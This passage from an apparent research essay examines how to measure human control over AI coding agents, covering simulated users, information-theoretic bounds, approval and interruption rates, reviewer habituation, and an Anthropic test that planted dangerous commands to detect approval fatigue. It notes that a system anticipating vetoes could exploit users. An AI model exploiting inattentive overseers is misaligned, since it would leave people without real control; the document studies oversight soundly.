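Thousands of sessions with paid participants are expensive, so a researcher might use language models to play the users. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) show in *SWE-WhatIf* how well this works for coding agents (AI systems that write and run code for a programmer). Their software extracts a profile of the user from a recording of a real session: what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. A language model then uses the profile to play that user with a different agent. A researcher could write several such profiles for one project and assign them at random, which would be a preference intervention.

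The simulated replies still only roughly match the real ones. Kim and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the two were in content and style in 89 recorded sessions. Their simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three replies in a row, higher than any of the three alternatives they tested.

The simulators' mistakes would distort a measurement of control in different directions. One alternative simulator follows a script of the user's recorded messages. When the new agent did something the script did not cover, this simulator mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on, which happened at least once in 96% of the replays examined. This passivity would make a responsive AI system look unresponsive, because the system would never receive the assigned preference. Another alternative simulator often states all its requests in its first messages. This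 could make people appear to have more control than they do, since real users may work out what they want only as they go.

Simulators can also show what an interface allows without showing what people would do with it. A simulated user doesn't become less attentive after fifty approvals unless it is programmed to, and it keeps its assigned preference even when a persuasive draft would have changed a person's mind. Simulation is therefore better suited to estimating what Chin and colleagues call intrinsic variety than what they call effective variety. It would be sensible to use simulated users to compare many interfaces, then test the most promising ones with people.

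### A floor from ordinary logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a cheaper way to get a minimum figure for goal revelation, the information that events carry about the goal someone is pursuing. It needs only two averages. P is the share of runs in which people reach the goal they are pursuing, and K is the average number of listed goals that a run satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If there are N equally likely goals, a goal picked at random from the list comes true with probability K/N. Goal revelation is then at least

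P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

The formula is the relative entropy between the success rate when people pursue a goal and the success rate by chance. Like a permutation test, the proof compares real pairs of goals and events with randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information measures how much the two differ. The formula records only whether the goal came true in each pair. Discarding the other details can only reduce the measured difference, so the formula's result can't exceed the mutual information.

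The figures below are for eight goals, so complete revelation would be 3 bits.

| Pursued goal reached | Goals satisfied per run | Guaranteed goal revelation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.25 bits |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 bits |
| 20% | 1 | 0.03 bits |
| 12.5% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 4 | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 7.2 | 0 bits |

At a 20% success rate, the guaranteed minimum influence is close to zero, because chance alone would give 12.5%. Complete failure guarantees more influence, because a system that satisfies some goal on every run but never the one a person pursues must be responding to that person, though in the wrong way. The last row describes a popular result that satisfies nine goals in ten whatever people want, so people's success there is no evidence that they influenced it.

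Because both statistics are simple averages, estimating the floor takes far less data than estimating the full table. In 200 runs with a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Even if the true rate were 86%, about two standard errors lower, the floor would still be 2.0 bits.

The difficulty is finding out which goal people were pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the estimate can be no more accurate than the labels given to people's goals, and that it also depends on the list of goals and on where one run ends and the next begins. They advise using the floor only to monitor a system, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

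Confounding can also make logs misleading. In the earlier tax receipts example, the council gets what it wants every year, so the floor for its two goals, spending and saving, is 1 bit, even though its preference has no influence on the budget. Assigning goals at random would remove the confounding and provide the labels.

### A person's share of an aided decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy to estimate how much a person contributes to a decision made with automated help. In one application, a system classifies something it has detected, and a person then chooses whether to engage it. If Y is the system's classification and Z is whether the engagement happens, the person's share is

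H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the classification is known, and in this application all of it comes from the person. The share is 0% if the person always follows the system and 100% if what the person does is independent of the classification. If the system gives each classification half the time and the person follows each nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so the share is 47%.

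By the same ratio, the official in the earlier example, who approves nine in ten random drafts, has a share of 5%. That share would shrink if the drafts became more varied, even if the official's behaviour stayed the same.

The ratio counts any variation that the system doesn't explain toward the person's share, whether or not it reflects what the person wants. Someone who overrules the system after spotting its mistakes and someone who presses the wrong button one time in ten could both have a share of 47%. Intervening to set each person's preference would distinguish them, because the second person's mistakes would stay the same whatever the preference.

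Douer and Meyer predict the operator's share before anyone uses a system by assuming a rational person who knows the automation's sensitivity and threshold. A tired or mistrustful operator could have a different share in practice, so an auditor would need to measure real decisions as well as calculate the ideal ones.

### How often people approve, interrupt and edit

The largest counts of approvals come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a single step, such as running a command. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

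If each answer depends only on what the user wants, the formula h(p) converts these rates to 0.19 bits per permission prompt and 0.96 bits per plan. These are upper limits on what the answers can reveal about users' preferences when the prompt is known. The true values would be this high only if users never answered carelessly and every prompt had the same chance of approval. If every user approved the same 94% of prompts and half of users approved each of the other 6%, the approval rate would still be 97%, but the average would fall to 0.06 bits per prompt.

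Users control a coding agent mainly through what they write to it, which approval rates don't measure. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These programmers are early adopters, and a language model identified the pushback, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, and the contrast suggests that a log of approvals can miss most of the steering.

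Baumann and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote with what the programmers kept. About 59% of the agents' code survived into the saved version of the project. The largest loss, about 30%, was code that the programmer chose not to save. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the saved code, 65% survived. Baumann and colleagues note that more code may have survived in these sessions because the agent's work was better or because people examined it less.

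Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions in advance less often than new users but interrupt the agent more often while it is working, according to earlier Anthropic data summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. An interruption can carry more information than a rejection, because the user can say what to do instead.

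Part of the change may come from the product's settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may simply have adjusted the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval as the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans with an automated classifier that checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so approval rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring oversight from the code that runs an agent, without running it. This could show which approvals the software requires, but not whether people read the requests.

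Counting decisions is another way to describe the division of control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

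That pattern resembles a council that sets priorities and leaves the drafting to someone else. But these percentages can't be converted to bits, because they count every decision equally. Choosing what to build might settle most of what the user cares about, while a hundred choices about files might not affect any of it. The classifier identifies who made each decision, but it doesn't show whether a user with a different preference would have decided differently.

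### When reviewers approve more

Programmers also review finished work from coding agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how reviewers' behaviour changes with practice. It covered 400 reviewers of public software projects and 11,429 of their reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones.

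When the reviews were divided into tenths by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The maximum information that the decision to approve or not could carry rose from 0.85 to 0.98 bits per review, because the approval rate moved closer to one half. A reader who saw only the figures in bits might conclude that the reviewers had gained control.

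The result reverses if the analyst counts approvals, requests for changes and comment-only reviews separately. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the uncertainty about the reviewer's response fell from 1.30 to 1.25 bits. An analyst could therefore report either a gain or a loss from the same reviews by choosing how to group the responses. Neither figure measures how far the responses depended on what the reviewers wanted.

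Yu and colleagues think reviewers have become less careful. They found that the size of the proposed changes stayed about the same and that approval of human programmers' work in the same projects declined. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly and accept that they can't establish the cause. A later analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), suggests that the shift in approvals may be too small to detect in the wording of reviewers' comments.

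### Testing why people approve

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts suit almost everyone, that the AI system has anticipated what people will accept, or that people have stopped reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The 97% approval rate isn't evidence of fatigue by itself, since most permission prompts are probably for harmless commands. Testing for fatigue requires showing people a prompt they ought to reject.

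Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a special environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

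People approved dangerous commands more often later in a session, which is strong evidence of inattention because better drafts can't explain it. The overall rate may be less typical, since the testers knew someone was evaluating them and had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic ran the study to decide whether its classifier could replace manual approval, so an independent replication would be useful.

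A worked example shows how little such approvals can reveal. If half of all prompts were dangerous, and people rejected 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest, knowing whether a person had approved a prompt would provide 0.03 bits of information about whether it was dangerous, compared with 1 bit from a perfect reviewer. This calculation illustrates the method and isn't an estimate for Claude Code, because it combines data from testers and ordinary users and assumes far more danger than real sessions contain.

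Planted drafts can reveal inattention, but not whether a system anticipates the veto. To test for anticipation, the researcher has to change what people want before the system writes its draft, while keeping their explicit instructions the same. The table shows the result expected from each test if only one explanation were true.

| Why people approve | Planted draft that people should reject | New preference, same instructions | Bits of influence for the preference |
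|---|---|---|---|
| The usual draft suits almost everyone | Most people reject it | The draft stays the same | Close to 0 |
| The system anticipates the veto | Most people reject it | The draft changes | Can exceed 1 |
| People have stopped reading | Most people approve it | The draft stays the same | 0 |

More than one of these explanations can apply to a real system. If people approve the planted draft but the system's own drafts still follow their preferences, they have influence as long as the system keeps predicting what they want. They would not notice if it stopped. Changing the fallback, as in the agenda-setter model, could then help show whether the system uses its predictions to serve them or exploit them.

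Researchers can run both tests on a working system if the planted draft can't take effect. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it.
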